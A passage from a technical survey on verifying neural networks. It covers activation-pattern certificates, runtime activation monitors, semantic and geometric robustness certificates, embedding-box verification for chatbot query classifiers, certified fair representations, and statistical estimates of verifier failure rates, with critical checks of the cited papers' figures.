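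In larger networks, linear regions are too small to be useful for transfer. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) finds that the overwhelming majority of regions contain at most one training example once a network is well trained. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites several works that find the same for sufficiently expressive networks. In an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, Gopinath and colleagues verified 3,600 patterns that fixed the neurons up to the fifth of six hidden layers. Together these patterns covered 5,532 of 384,221 known inputs, or about 1.5 per pattern.

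### Leaving some neurons free

A partial pattern fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free. Its region is the union of the linear regions for every combination of the free neurons' states, so it can contain many more inputs than a single linear region. But the verifier again has to consider both states of each free neuron, and the larger region is more likely to contain a counterexample.

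Gopinath and colleagues find partial patterns in two ways. One starts from the full pattern of a single input and frees the neurons of the last layer, then those of the layer before, and so on. After each step, the verifier Reluplex checks that the property still holds. If a check fails, the program restores the layer it has just freed and tries to free its neurons one at a time.

The number of neurons the pattern must fix, and the number of images it matches, depend heavily on the starting image. On an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, one search that started from an image of a six needed to fix only the first layer and one neuron in the second, and the resulting pattern matched 3,904 training images. A search that started from a nine needed to fix all 100 neurons, and its pattern matched one image.

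The other method uses a single hidden layer. It records which of the layer's neurons are on for each training input and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from those states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. If Reluplex finds a counterexample to a pattern, the program fixes the states of more neurons and tries again.

A pattern at one hidden layer resembles a proof-sharing template with no upper limits. If the pattern requires a neuron to be on, any positive value fits, but the proof then has to cover every positive value that the earlier layers can produce.

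In the ACAS Xu network, a candidate pattern at the fifth layer for the advisory "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 inputs, about 28 per cent of the total. To prove that the pattern implied this advisory, the researchers had to strengthen it until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so the proved pattern may match fewer inputs.

They then used the pattern to reuse proof effort. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every input in a set A leads to "clear of conflict". If the verifier has already shown that the pattern implies this advisory, it only has to show that every input in A produces the pattern, which requires analyzing a shorter network. For one such property, proving that the pattern implies the advisory took 5 minutes and proving that the inputs produce the pattern took 2, whereas a direct proof took 31. A later proof about the same advisory could skip the 5-minute step. For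 two other properties, no single pattern covered all the known inputs in A, so the researchers had to verify the uncovered parts separately.

### Mining a pattern for a whole class

Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class, using neurons from every layer. They call it a neural activation pattern, or NAP. To mine it, a program runs all the training images of the class through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. A tolerance δ decides which neurons the pattern fixes:

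- if a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be on;
- if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them, the pattern requires it to be off;
- otherwise, the pattern leaves it free.

Lowering δ makes a pattern stricter. In a six-neuron example from the paper, one class has ten training points. Eight of them produce the states on, off, off, on, off, on, and the other two differ only in the second neuron. With δ = 1, the pattern fixes every neuron except the second and matches all ten points. With δ = 0.8, the pattern also fixes the second neuron as off, so it matches only eight.

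The verifier, Marabou, then has to prove that the class's score exceeds every other score for all inputs that match the pattern. Fixing a neuron helps because only free neurons can still require a split. If a neuron is fixed on, Marabou replaces its ReLU with the equation output = input and the condition input ≥ 0. If it is fixed off, the output is 0.

The table adds up the MNIST results for all ten digits. None of the 10,000 test images was used in the mining.

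| Tolerance δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Coverage drops quickly because the exclusions accumulate. At δ = 0.99, each fixed neuron can exclude up to 1 per cent of the class's training images, and a pattern fixes hundreds of neurons.

### Verified coverage

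A match with a mined pattern proves nothing until a verifier has confirmed the pattern. Geng and colleagues did this for the digit 1 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every matching input in the entire input space as a 1. This pattern matches 84 per cent of the test images of ones, whereas certified balls contain none of them. The pattern at δ = 1 was too loose, since Marabou found matching inputs that the network misclassified even inside a ball of radius 0.2 around one image.

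They report a proof without a ball only for the digit 1. In their other experiments, an input must match the pattern and also lie within a stated distance of a given image. They took seven MNIST images from the 2021 verification competition for which an adversarial example was already known. With patterns mined at δ = 0.99, Marabou verified all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3.

The network has not changed and the adversarial examples are still in the balls around these images, although Geng and colleagues describe the images as having become robust. The certificate no longer has to cover the adversarial examples because they don't match the pattern. An attacker can still use them unless the system checks each input's pattern and rejects inputs that don't match.

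The CIFAR-10 experiments used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, again combined every pattern with a ball, and checked only one wrong class per image. With δ = 0.9, Marabou verified six of seven images at ε = 0.012 and three at ε = 0.12. A tolerance this strict may cover very few images, since patterns mined at δ = 0.9 on MNIST matched fewer than 8 per cent of the test images.

### Minimal patterns

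Many of the neurons in a mined pattern may be unnecessary for the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for a minimal pattern, one that the verifier can no longer prove if any of its fixed neurons is freed. A class can have several minimal patterns, possibly of different sizes. The paper offers three search methods.

Coarsen frees one neuron at a time, calls Marabou, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails, so it needs one call per neuron. StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons in each round, so it needs far fewer calls but may stop at a pattern with more fixed neurons.

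For each of many adversarial examples, OptAdvPrune collects the neurons whose states differ from the mined pattern, because at least one of them must stay fixed to exclude the example. It then frees all the other neurons before calling the verifier. If the proof fails, the other methods can still start from the result.

The results for the digit 1, on the same four-layer network, are as follows.

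| Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test images of ones matched | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% | 1 |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% | 10² times larger |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% | 10³ times larger |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% | 10⁶ times larger |

Coarsen's patterns for the digits 0 and 4 matched 98.8 and 97.5 per cent of the test images of those digits. If the patterns hold without a ball, this is by far the widest coverage of unseen images in the work on transfer. However, the paper counts a pattern as verified whether the proof holds for every input that matches it or only for those within a ball, and it does not state which kind of proof it used for MNIST. If the proofs hold only within a ball, many of the matching images could lie outside the verified region.

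The starting figure of 70 per cent for the digit 1 also differs from the 84 per cent in the earlier paper, which used the same network and tolerance. Some patterns may not be minimal, because the program keeps a neuron fixed whenever Marabou reaches its five-minute limit.

The share of test images that match a pattern is a better guide to its usefulness than the estimated volume of its region. To estimate the volume, Geng and colleagues choose a central training image, move each pixel up and down separately until the pattern breaks, and multiply the resulting widths. This ignores how pixels interact, because changing two pixels at once may break a pattern that survives either change alone. The largest gain in volume, for the digit 4, is a factor of 10⁹, but with 784 pixels, a box grows by this factor if each side becomes only 2.7 per cent longer.

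The approach does not yet extend to large networks. The researchers estimated patterns for five ImageNet classes from the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, but no verifier could check them. On average, a pattern matched about 40 per cent of its class's training images.

### Matching a new input

Checking a new input against a pattern takes one forward pass, which computes all the activations, and one comparison per fixed neuron. The forward pass alone gives the input's class, but a match also shows that every input with the same pattern gets that class.

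A match does not guarantee that the new input is robust, since it may lie at the edge of the region. In the small network, the pattern with the first neuron on and the second off certifies class A. The input (0.35, 0.65) matches, and its second pre-activation is −0.4. If each coordinate moves by up to r, this value changes by at most 2r, so the second neuron stays off for any r up to 0.2. The first neuron stays on under larger changes, so the input has an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.2. The input (0.5, 0.45) also matches, but its second pre-activation is only −0.05, so its certificate has a radius of 0.025, although its true robust radius is about 0.26.

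In a deeper network, a verifier can find such a radius by propagating a ball around the new input and checking that every fixed neuron keeps the required state. This is the containment check from proof sharing, with the activation pattern as the template.

If an input matches a verified pattern at a hidden layer, the system can also stop the forward pass there and return the proved class. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, but used patterns they had only tested on 5,000 validation images. Inference took 22 per cent less time, and accuracy fell from 99.43 to 99.03 per cent. Verified patterns would not have changed the network's answers.

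### Activation-pattern monitors

A related method checks patterns at run time without verifying them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records the patterns at a layer near the output for training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, the monitor stores these patterns and every pattern within a Hamming distance γ of one of them. It raises a warning if a new input's pattern is not stored for the class that the network predicts.

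The researchers tested monitors on MNIST and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The MNIST monitor tracked a layer of 40 neurons. The GTSRB monitor covered only the stop sign and tracked a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer. The last column shows false alarms as a share of all images, which can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Dataset | γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | False alarms |
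|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 29.6% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% | 12.1% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 4.2% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.1% |

Raising γ reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more errors. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the images. The monitor flagged about 69 per cent of these errors at γ = 0, but only about 16 per cent at γ = 2. A warning guarantees only that the pattern is new. The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the answer is right, since most misclassified images at γ = 2 produced familiar patterns.

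*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes monitors that record each neuron's lowest and highest value over the training data. These ranges form a box like a proof-sharing template, but the box comes without a proof. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, includes a method that selects neurons whose pre-activations always have the same sign for a class. It flags an input if too many of these neurons have values outside recorded bounds.

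Accepting inputs that deviate slightly from the pattern is harmless in a monitor, which guarantees nothing about the output, but it would invalidate a certificate. A minimal pattern fixes a neuron only if the verifier failed to prove the pattern without it. Unless the verifier ran out of time, some misclassified input deviates from the pattern in that neuron alone. A system that allowed a single deviation would accept that input.

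### Consistent answers and correct answers

Verifying a pattern shows that the network treats a set of inputs consistently, but people might not give all those inputs the same label. As with templates, the network's activations define the region, so if the network is excessively invariant and ignores changes that should alter the label, the region can include inputs from different classes.

For the four-layer MNIST network, some of this invariance follows from the layer sizes. An image has 784 pixels and the first layer has 256 neurons, so the pixels can change in at least 528 independent directions without altering any neuron's value. If the pixel values stay within the permitted range, the changed image matches the same patterns as the original, so no condition on the neurons can limit how different these images look.

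Patterns can also identify groups of inputs that a network misclassifies in the same way. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that the network classified as a 2, extracted its pattern, and computed a box of images inside the pattern's region. The network misclassifies every image in the box as a 2. They present this as a debugging aid, since developers can retrain the network on those images.

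Geng and colleagues address part of this problem by looking at MNIST test images that match the pattern of a digit other than their label, such as an image labelled 7 that matches the pattern for 1. They argue that in many of these cases the label is wrong and a person would agree with the network. They suggest that, apart from such noisy images, all inputs with the same label follow the same pattern. They also proved that at δ = 0.99 no input can match the patterns of two different digits.

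Their own figures don't support that last claim. At δ = 0.99, 2,185 of the 10,000 test images fail to match their own digit's pattern, far more than mislabelling could explain. The argument about labels is more plausible, because at that tolerance only 24 matches are with another digit's pattern. But the researchers based it on their own reading of selected examples, without independent raters. It also concerns only collected images, and a test set contains almost none of the strange inputs that a pattern's region can include.

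Deliberately altered images are a harder test. On VGG-19, Geng and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each image they selected, and the estimated patterns rejected all of them. However, the attacks were designed only to change the class, not to match the new class's pattern. If an altered photograph of a car, like the one Sabour and colleagues made, matches a verified pattern for "dog", the car will be certified as a dog.

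For networks with few inputs, people can inspect the region directly. Gopinath and colleagues converted ACAS Xu patterns into ranges for quantities such as the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft, and experts on the system confirmed that the advisory was right for the examples they reviewed. A reader could not tell from a list of ranges for 784 pixels whether every image in the region shows a 1.

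## Regions defined by meaning

A condition on a network's own neurons can group inputs that people would keep apart. Another approach starts from a change that people consider harmless, such as a rotation by a few degrees or a switch to a synonym. The engineer describes every input that the change can produce, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives all of them one class. If T(x, t) is the result of applying the change to x with setting t, and P is the set of allowed settings, the certificate states that

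for every t in P, class(N(T(x, t))) = class(N(x)).

For a rotation, t is the angle, and P might run from −2 to 2 degrees. The network gives a second input x′ the same class as x if some t in P transforms x into x′, however far apart their pixels or activations are. The certificate assumes, without proof, that the transformation preserves the correct label for every t in P. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes a 9, so a network verified for the full circle would misclassify one of them.

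### Geometric changes to images

The set of all rotations of an image is harder to describe than an ℓ∞ ball. A rotated pixel lands between the points of the original grid, so the software blends neighbouring pixels to find its brightness, which changes nonlinearly with the angle. According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), DeepG, a 2019 method by Balunović and colleagues, takes a range of settings and encloses all the resulting images in a larger region that linear constraints can describe. It then certifies that region with the verifier DeepPoly.

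*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) builds on an earlier method of finding such constraints that combines sampling with linear and Lipschitz optimisation. For each pixel, the earlier method computes the brightness at a series of angles and fits a straight line below the samples. The brightness might still dip below the line between two samples, but a Lipschitz constant limits how far. Suppose the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and the gap between the brightness and the line changes by at most 0.5 per degree. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so lowering the line by 0.025 makes it a valid bound for every angle. The 2024 paper uses lines with several straight pieces, which can follow the brightness curve more closely.

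The certificate reliably covers only copies that the rotation formula could have produced. It also covers some other images, such as a rotated copy with a little noise, because the verifier proves the property for the whole enclosure. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign is less likely to cover a second taken with the camera at a slightly different angle, because perspective, lighting and background also change, and the rotation formula describes none of these.

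Slow verification was long an obstacle, even with proof sharing. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier for graphics processors that is 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier ones. It is fast enough to use during training, and they also verified a network for autonomous driving. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, report that their open-source tool, Super-DeepG, is more precise and faster than earlier work.

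*TSS* (2020) certifies robustness to such transformations by randomised smoothing. For example, suppose a smoothed classifier changes an image's brightness by adding the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every pixel, and the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. Two brightness shifts add up to a single shift, so the smoothing formula for pixel noise also applies here, with the size of the shift replacing the pixel distance. The class stays the same for any shift up to 0.1 × 1.28, or about 0.13.

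On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that shift amounts to an ℓ2 distance of about 50, whereas the pixel-noise certificates for ImageNet had radii of 2 or less. A certificate can cover much larger changes when it is limited to one kind of change. Rotations need extra care because each one blends the pixels again, so two turns of 10 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one turn of 20. As with pixel noise, these certificates apply to the smoothed classifier and have a small chance of error.

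### Changes without a formula

No formula describes how a face looks in different light or with a different hairstyle. A generative model can take the formula's place. This is a network G that turns a vector, called a latent code, into a realistic image, and small movements of the code often change the image in ways that make sense to people. The certificate then covers a set Z of codes around the code z of the original image:

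for every z′ in Z, class(N(G(z′))) = class(N(G(z))).

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use a generative model's latent space to define which people in a set of images count as similar. They train a second network to give similar people nearby representations, and use randomised smoothing to prove that the representations are close. A robustness check on the final classifier then completes the proof that similar people are classified the same way. The method raised certified fairness by up to 90 per cent, with little effect on accuracy.

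Such a certificate depends on the generator's accuracy. If the generator cannot produce a stop sign under snow, the certificate does not cover snow. If moving the code also changes a detail that matters, such as the number on a speed limit sign, the region contains images that need different labels. The generator may also reproduce the original photograph only roughly, in which case the certificate applies to the reproduction and the photograph itself remains unverified.

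### Replacing words

The equivalent for text is a list of permitted substitutes for each word. A 20-word review with five substitutes per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 million billion, far too many to test one by one. *NLP Verification* describes how Jia and colleagues (2019) covered every version in a single verifier run. A language network represents each word as a vector, so the verifier can put a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position and pass the boxes through the network with interval propagation. Jia and colleagues also trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow.

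The certificate covers every sentence that the lists allow, but it depends on the lists being right. Replacing "good" with "best" is harmless in many film reviews, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. The region excludes paraphrases that reorder the sentence or use more words.

A 2021 method called ARC, which also appears in the survey part of *NLP Verification*, reuses verification work between the altered sentences. It verifies recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. Two altered sentences that begin with the same words have exactly the same hidden state until they diverge, so ARC computes that state once, stores it, and reuses it without a containment check.

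### Boxes around rewritten sentences

*NLP Verification* goes beyond single words to whole sentences. Its main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 queries related to this question, including ones that only look similar. A second dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, for chatbots that should not give medical advice. The method builds a region for each sentence in the class that matters:

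1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate altered versions with typing errors, changed words or a full rewrite by a language model.
3. Convert all the versions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, such as Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains the vectors.
5. Verify that a classifier assigns every point in the box to the intended class.

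A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the points, would fit more closely than a box, but the time to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. The classifiers in the main experiments take 30 numbers as input, so a hull around seven sentences would need on the order of 7¹⁵ (nearly five trillion) steps. The researchers instead rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box tighter with little extra computation.

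The verifier analyses only the classifier, a small network with layers of 128 and 2 neurons, and not the embedding model, which has 22 million parameters in its smallest version. The certificate covers a new sentence if the sentence's vector lies inside a verified box. Checking this takes one run of the embedding model and 30 pairs of comparisons per box.

The annual verification competition includes a benchmark made this way. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), each query concerns the smallest hypercube containing the embeddings of the altered versions of one sentence.

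### Verifiability against generalisability

*NLP Verification* measures the regions' verifiability and generalisability. Verifiability is the percentage of regions that the verifier can prove. Generalisability is the percentage of a separate collection of sentence vectors that fall inside at least one region. A set of tiny regions can have 100 per cent verifiability and still be useless if no new sentences fall inside them.

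The table compares four kinds of region, all for a classifier without robust training. The cubes extend a fixed distance ε from each sentence's vector in every direction, regardless of meaning. The single large box surrounds the whole class, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other class. ERAN, unlike Marabou, is an incomplete verifier.

| Regions | Altered sentences inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
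|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
| Robot: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot: boxes from word changes | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Robot: single large box | 50.91% | 0.00% | – |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | – |
| Medical: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical: boxes from rewrites | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
| Medical: single large box | 37.13% | 0.00% | – |

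The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost nothing new, while the single large box contains the most, but ERAN cannot verify it. Boxes built from altered sentences offer a better compromise. On the medical data, they have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet Marabou verifies many more of them. In 30 dimensions, 200 times the volume makes each side only about 19 per cent longer on average, so shape evidently matters as well as size.

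The paper calls the boxes with 47.67 and 28.74 per cent its most verifiable semantic regions, although the ranking depends on the verifier. These percentages include unseen sentences in all the boxes, proved or not, so they are not the share of unseen sentences with a certificate. With this classifier, Marabou proved fewer than one in eight of the robot boxes.

Training the classifier on the worst points found inside such boxes helps verification. After this training, Marabou proved 45.12 per cent of the word-change boxes and 82.24 per cent of the medical rewrite boxes. Adding the altered sentences to the training data helped much less and often made verification harder.

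The "unseen" test sentences are altered versions of the training sentences around which the researchers drew the boxes. In a later experiment, the researchers counted only sentences in proved regions, and the best classifiers reached 21.65 per cent for robot questions and 70.6 per cent for medical queries. The shares of regions proved were almost identical, at 21.89 and 73.47 per cent. One would expect this match if the test sentences were the ones that had defined the boxes, and there are as many test sentences as altered versions generated. These figures may therefore be a poor guide to how the classifiers would handle questions from a new user.

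### The embedding gap

A verified box is a set of vectors, but an engineer wants a guarantee about sentences. *NLP Verification* calls this mismatch the embedding gap. For example, suppose three versions of "Are you a robot?" have the two-number vectors (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.35) and (0.4, 0.5). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. A fourth paraphrase at (0.45, 0.4) falls outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. An unrelated question at (0.25, 0.45) falls inside, so the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a question about robots.

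Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. The verifier has to check them anyway, so it may reject a region because of a misclassified vector that no text could produce.

Some regions include sentences that don't belong there because altering a sentence can change its meaning. The language model Vicuna, asked to rephrase a user's question about whether the chatbot is human, produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. One judged that the label was still correct for 78 per cent of Vicuna's rewrites of the robot sentences, and the other for 70 per cent. They often disagreed about which rewrites had the correct label, partly because it is unclear which questions require the chatbot to identify itself.

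The researchers tried removing rewrites whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. This shrank the boxes and raised the share of robot regions proved from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent. But the filter relies on the embedding whose reliability is in doubt, so it keeps a sentence with a different meaning if the embedding places it close to the original.

To measure the remaining problem, the researchers looked for altered sentences of the other class inside the proved regions. In the worst case they found some in 3 of the 3,400 robot regions, an embedding error of 0.09 per cent. One of these sentences was "You a chump". The percentage is low partly because it is calculated over all the regions, of which Marabou had proved only about 740. Among the proved regions, the rate was about 0.4 per cent. The medical regions contained no sentences of the other class. These results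 depend on the sentences the researchers generated, and a search aimed at finding such cases might turn up more.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on distances between embeddings. It found that purely geometric comparisons of sentence embeddings could not accurately tell whether a sentence contains a given statement. A language model trained to detect whether one text follows from another was right 92.8 per cent of the time. A system could use such a model to screen sentences that fall inside a verified box and catch some that have the wrong meaning, but the model also makes mistakes. It accepted 285 of the 2,156 statements that the sentences supposedly did not contain, although some of these were true in context.

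### Certified fair representations

If a rule defines similarity exactly, an engineer can close this gap by proving a limit on how far apart the representations of similar inputs can be. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) does this for individual fairness, the requirement that a system treat similar people alike. In this method, a regulator writes the similarity rule, a data producer trains an encoder f that converts a person's record into a vector, and a data consumer, such as a bank, trains a classifier h on the vectors. The full model is M(x) = h(f(x)).

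The rule might count two people as similar if their categorical attributes other than race are the same and their numerical attributes, such as income, differ by at most α. Let S(x) be the set of all people similar to x, including people who appear in no dataset. The certificate combines two proofs.

1. The producer calculates the largest distance ε between f(x) and the vector of anyone in S(x). So for every x′ in S(x), ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.
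2. The consumer proves that h is constant within that distance. So for every vector v with ‖v − f(x)‖∞ ≤ ε, h(v) = h(f(x)).

For any x′ in S(x), the producer's bound means f(x′) is one of the vectors v in the consumer's proof. Therefore h(f(x′)) = h(f(x)), so M(x′) = M(x).

This completes the transfer argument. The regulator's rule defines which inputs are similar to x, the producer proves that their representations are within ε of f(x), and the consumer proves that the decision is the same for all representations within that distance. The consumer needs only f(x) and ε, and never sees the rule or the person's record.

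Suppose the encoder outputs one number, 2 × income + 0.05 × r, where income is on a scale from 0 to 1 and r is 0 or 1 depending on race. An applicant with an income of 0.50 and r = 0 gets 1.00. With α = 0.02, similar applicants have incomes from 0.48 to 0.52 and either value of r, so their outputs range from 0.96 to 1.09. The largest distance from 1.00 is 0.09. If the bank approves everyone above 0.85, its decision is the same for all outputs within 0.09 of 1.00, from 0.91 to 1.09, and the certificate holds.

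If the bank's threshold were 0.93, every similar applicant would still be approved, but the proof would fail because the interval extends down to 0.91. Ruoss and colleagues accept this loss of precision in exchange for a simple region that the producer can pass on. Both calculations use mixed-integer programming, so each is exact on its own.

Training makes small values of ε more likely. The producer repeatedly searches for a similar person whose vector is more than a chosen distance δ away, then adjusts the encoder to bring the two vectors closer. Giving everyone the same vector would meet this goal but make the encoder useless, so the producer also trains it to preserve the information needed for prediction. Training doesn't guarantee that everyone similar ends up within δ, so the producer still calculates ε for each person. In tests on five datasets, using people who were not in the training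 data, the method certified up to 72.6 per cent more people than standard training.

A certificate for x does not extend to an applicant who is connected to x only through a chain of similar applicants. Suppose x has an income of 0.50. An applicant with 0.52 is similar to x, and one with 0.53 is similar to the applicant with 0.52, but 0.53 is too far from 0.50 under the rule, so the applicant with 0.53 needs a new value of ε.

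The bank might still be able to reuse its own proof, by the reasoning behind the r − d rule. Once it has verified a radius around f(x), it can certify another person, y, if the distance from f(x) to f(y) plus y's own ε is at most that radius. With the threshold at 0.85, the bank can verify any radius below 0.15. An applicant with an income of 0.51 and r = 0 gets 1.02, which is 0.02 from f(x), and has an ε of 0.09. These add up to 0.11, which is less than 0.15, so the bank needs no new proof.

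Paraphrase resists this method because, without a rule that generates every paraphrase, the producer has no set S(x) over which to calculate ε.

### Certificates for language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a recent certification method for language models, narrows the question by limiting the number of words that may change. Its certificates are statistical and apply to a smoothed classifier, which hides random words, fills the gaps with similar words, has the language model classify the result, and takes a majority vote over many versions. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

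If the text has n words and each version keeps s of them, the chance that a version keeps at least one of d changed words is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Changing d words can then move the probability of any class by at most γΔ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how stable the answers are when words change. The certificate holds if the top class leads every other class by more than 2γΔ.

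The number of changed words a certificate covers depends heavily on γ. For example, if a text has 20 words, each version keeps 4 of them, and the top class leads by 0.9 to 0.1, the certificate covers two changed words when γ = 1 and six when γ = 0.5. The certification procedure takes γ as an input, so a value that is too low would produce certificates that cover too many changed words.

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 at 95 per cent confidence. The average certificate covered 1.58 changed words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. The best earlier method they tested averaged 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92.

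The guarantee may also have a flaw. The proof assumes that two texts that differ only in hidden words become identical once the gaps are filled. But the method fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, so the filled-in versions could differ. The stated confidence level does not seem to account for this.

Even a correct certificate of this kind would not cover exactly the paraphrases of an input. One of the examples in *CluCERT* is a review that describes an airline's response to delays as "thoughtful". Changing this word to "polite" can flip a model's verdict from positive to negative, and a certificate for one changed word would rule that out. But it would also rule out a flip when the word is changed to "rude", which should change the verdict. A paraphrase in a different word order can differ from the original at almost every position, so the certificate would not cover it.

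*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. It finds that such changes shift the average output of a model's components in a consistent direction, and that correcting for this shift lets more individual examples pass certification. It also gives guarantees for a whole population of inputs. Because the changes are random, these results apply better to ordinary variation in wording than to wording chosen by an attacker.

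Other work only measures consistency. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests guard models, which score a chatbot's answers for safety. One language model paraphrases each answer, and another removes paraphrases that change the meaning. The paper then compares the guard model's scores for the remaining paraphrases. Training on these sets of paraphrases is meant to make the scores agree, but it doesn't prove that they will agree for other paraphrases.

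*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does offer proofs, by restricting them to finite lists. For each text x, the user supplies one list of edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms or a change from active to passive voice, and one list of edits that alter it, such as a negation or a different name. With E as the embedding model, exact arithmetic then gives

gap = smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the altering edits − largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the preserving edits.

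If the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.09 for two edits that preserve meaning, and 0.16 and 0.25 for two that alter it, the gap is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. A positive gap proves that the embedding separates the two lists around this text. Adding edits can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, so a result for a short list may not hold for a longer one.

The largest distance over the preserving edits has the same role as ε in the fairness certificate. In the example it is 0.3, the square root of 0.09. If a verifier proved that a classifier gives one answer within 0.3 of E(x), both preserving edits would get that answer. The altering edits, at distances of 0.4 and 0.5, would lie outside the verified ball. A paraphrase missing from the list would need its own check, because its embedding could also lie outside the ball.

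## What verified examples say about unseen inputs

Some new inputs lie in no verified region. The best templates of Sprecher and colleagues matched 65.2 per cent of the regions around unseen MNIST images. If there is no time to verify an unmatched input from scratch, earlier results can still show how likely it is to have the property. The alternative is to prove something about every possible input in advance.

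### Estimating a rate from a test sample

Suppose engineers draw 300 inputs at random from the population the network will face, and the verifier certifies all of them. If the verifier failed on 1 per cent of the population, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. With no failures in n inputs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 inputs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

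The same reasoning applies when there are many failures. Tjeng and colleagues certified 95.62 per cent of 10,000 MNIST test images, which implies a rate of about 95.2 to 96.0 per cent for new digits from the same source. When a verifier runs out of time on some inputs, the certified share underestimates the robust share, because some of the undecided inputs are robust too.

These limits describe the population as a whole. Suppose 0.5 per cent of digits are smudged and the verifier fails on every smudged one. A sample of 300 digits has a 22 per cent chance of containing no smudged ones. In that case, the conclusion that the verifier fails on fewer than 1 per cent of digits would be correct, but it would still fail on any new digit that is smudged.

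If a new input resembles a particular verified one, the relevant figure is the failure rate among similar inputs, and estimating it takes a separate sample. If 30 of the 300 inputs are sevens in a certain handwriting and all 30 pass, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 9.5 per cent. To prove a limit of 1 per cent for each of 20 such groups, with 95 per cent confidence that all 20 limits hold, the engineers would need about 600 inputs per group, or 12,000 in total. They must also define the groups before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose groups that contain only passing inputs.

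The inputs must also be independent. The engineers learn little more about other signs from three hundred consecutive frames of one stop sign than from a single frame.

The estimate also stops applying if the population changes. Suppose the verifier fails on 0.2 per cent of daytime photographs and 20 per cent of night-time ones. If 2 per cent of the photographs are taken at night, the overall failure rate is 0.6 per cent. If that share rises to half, the failure rate rises to 10.1 per cent, although neither the network nor its results on either kind of photograph have changed.

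An attacker causes a more extreme shift in the input distribution. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about 1,000 of every million inputs still fail, and an attacker who finds one of them can submit it every time.

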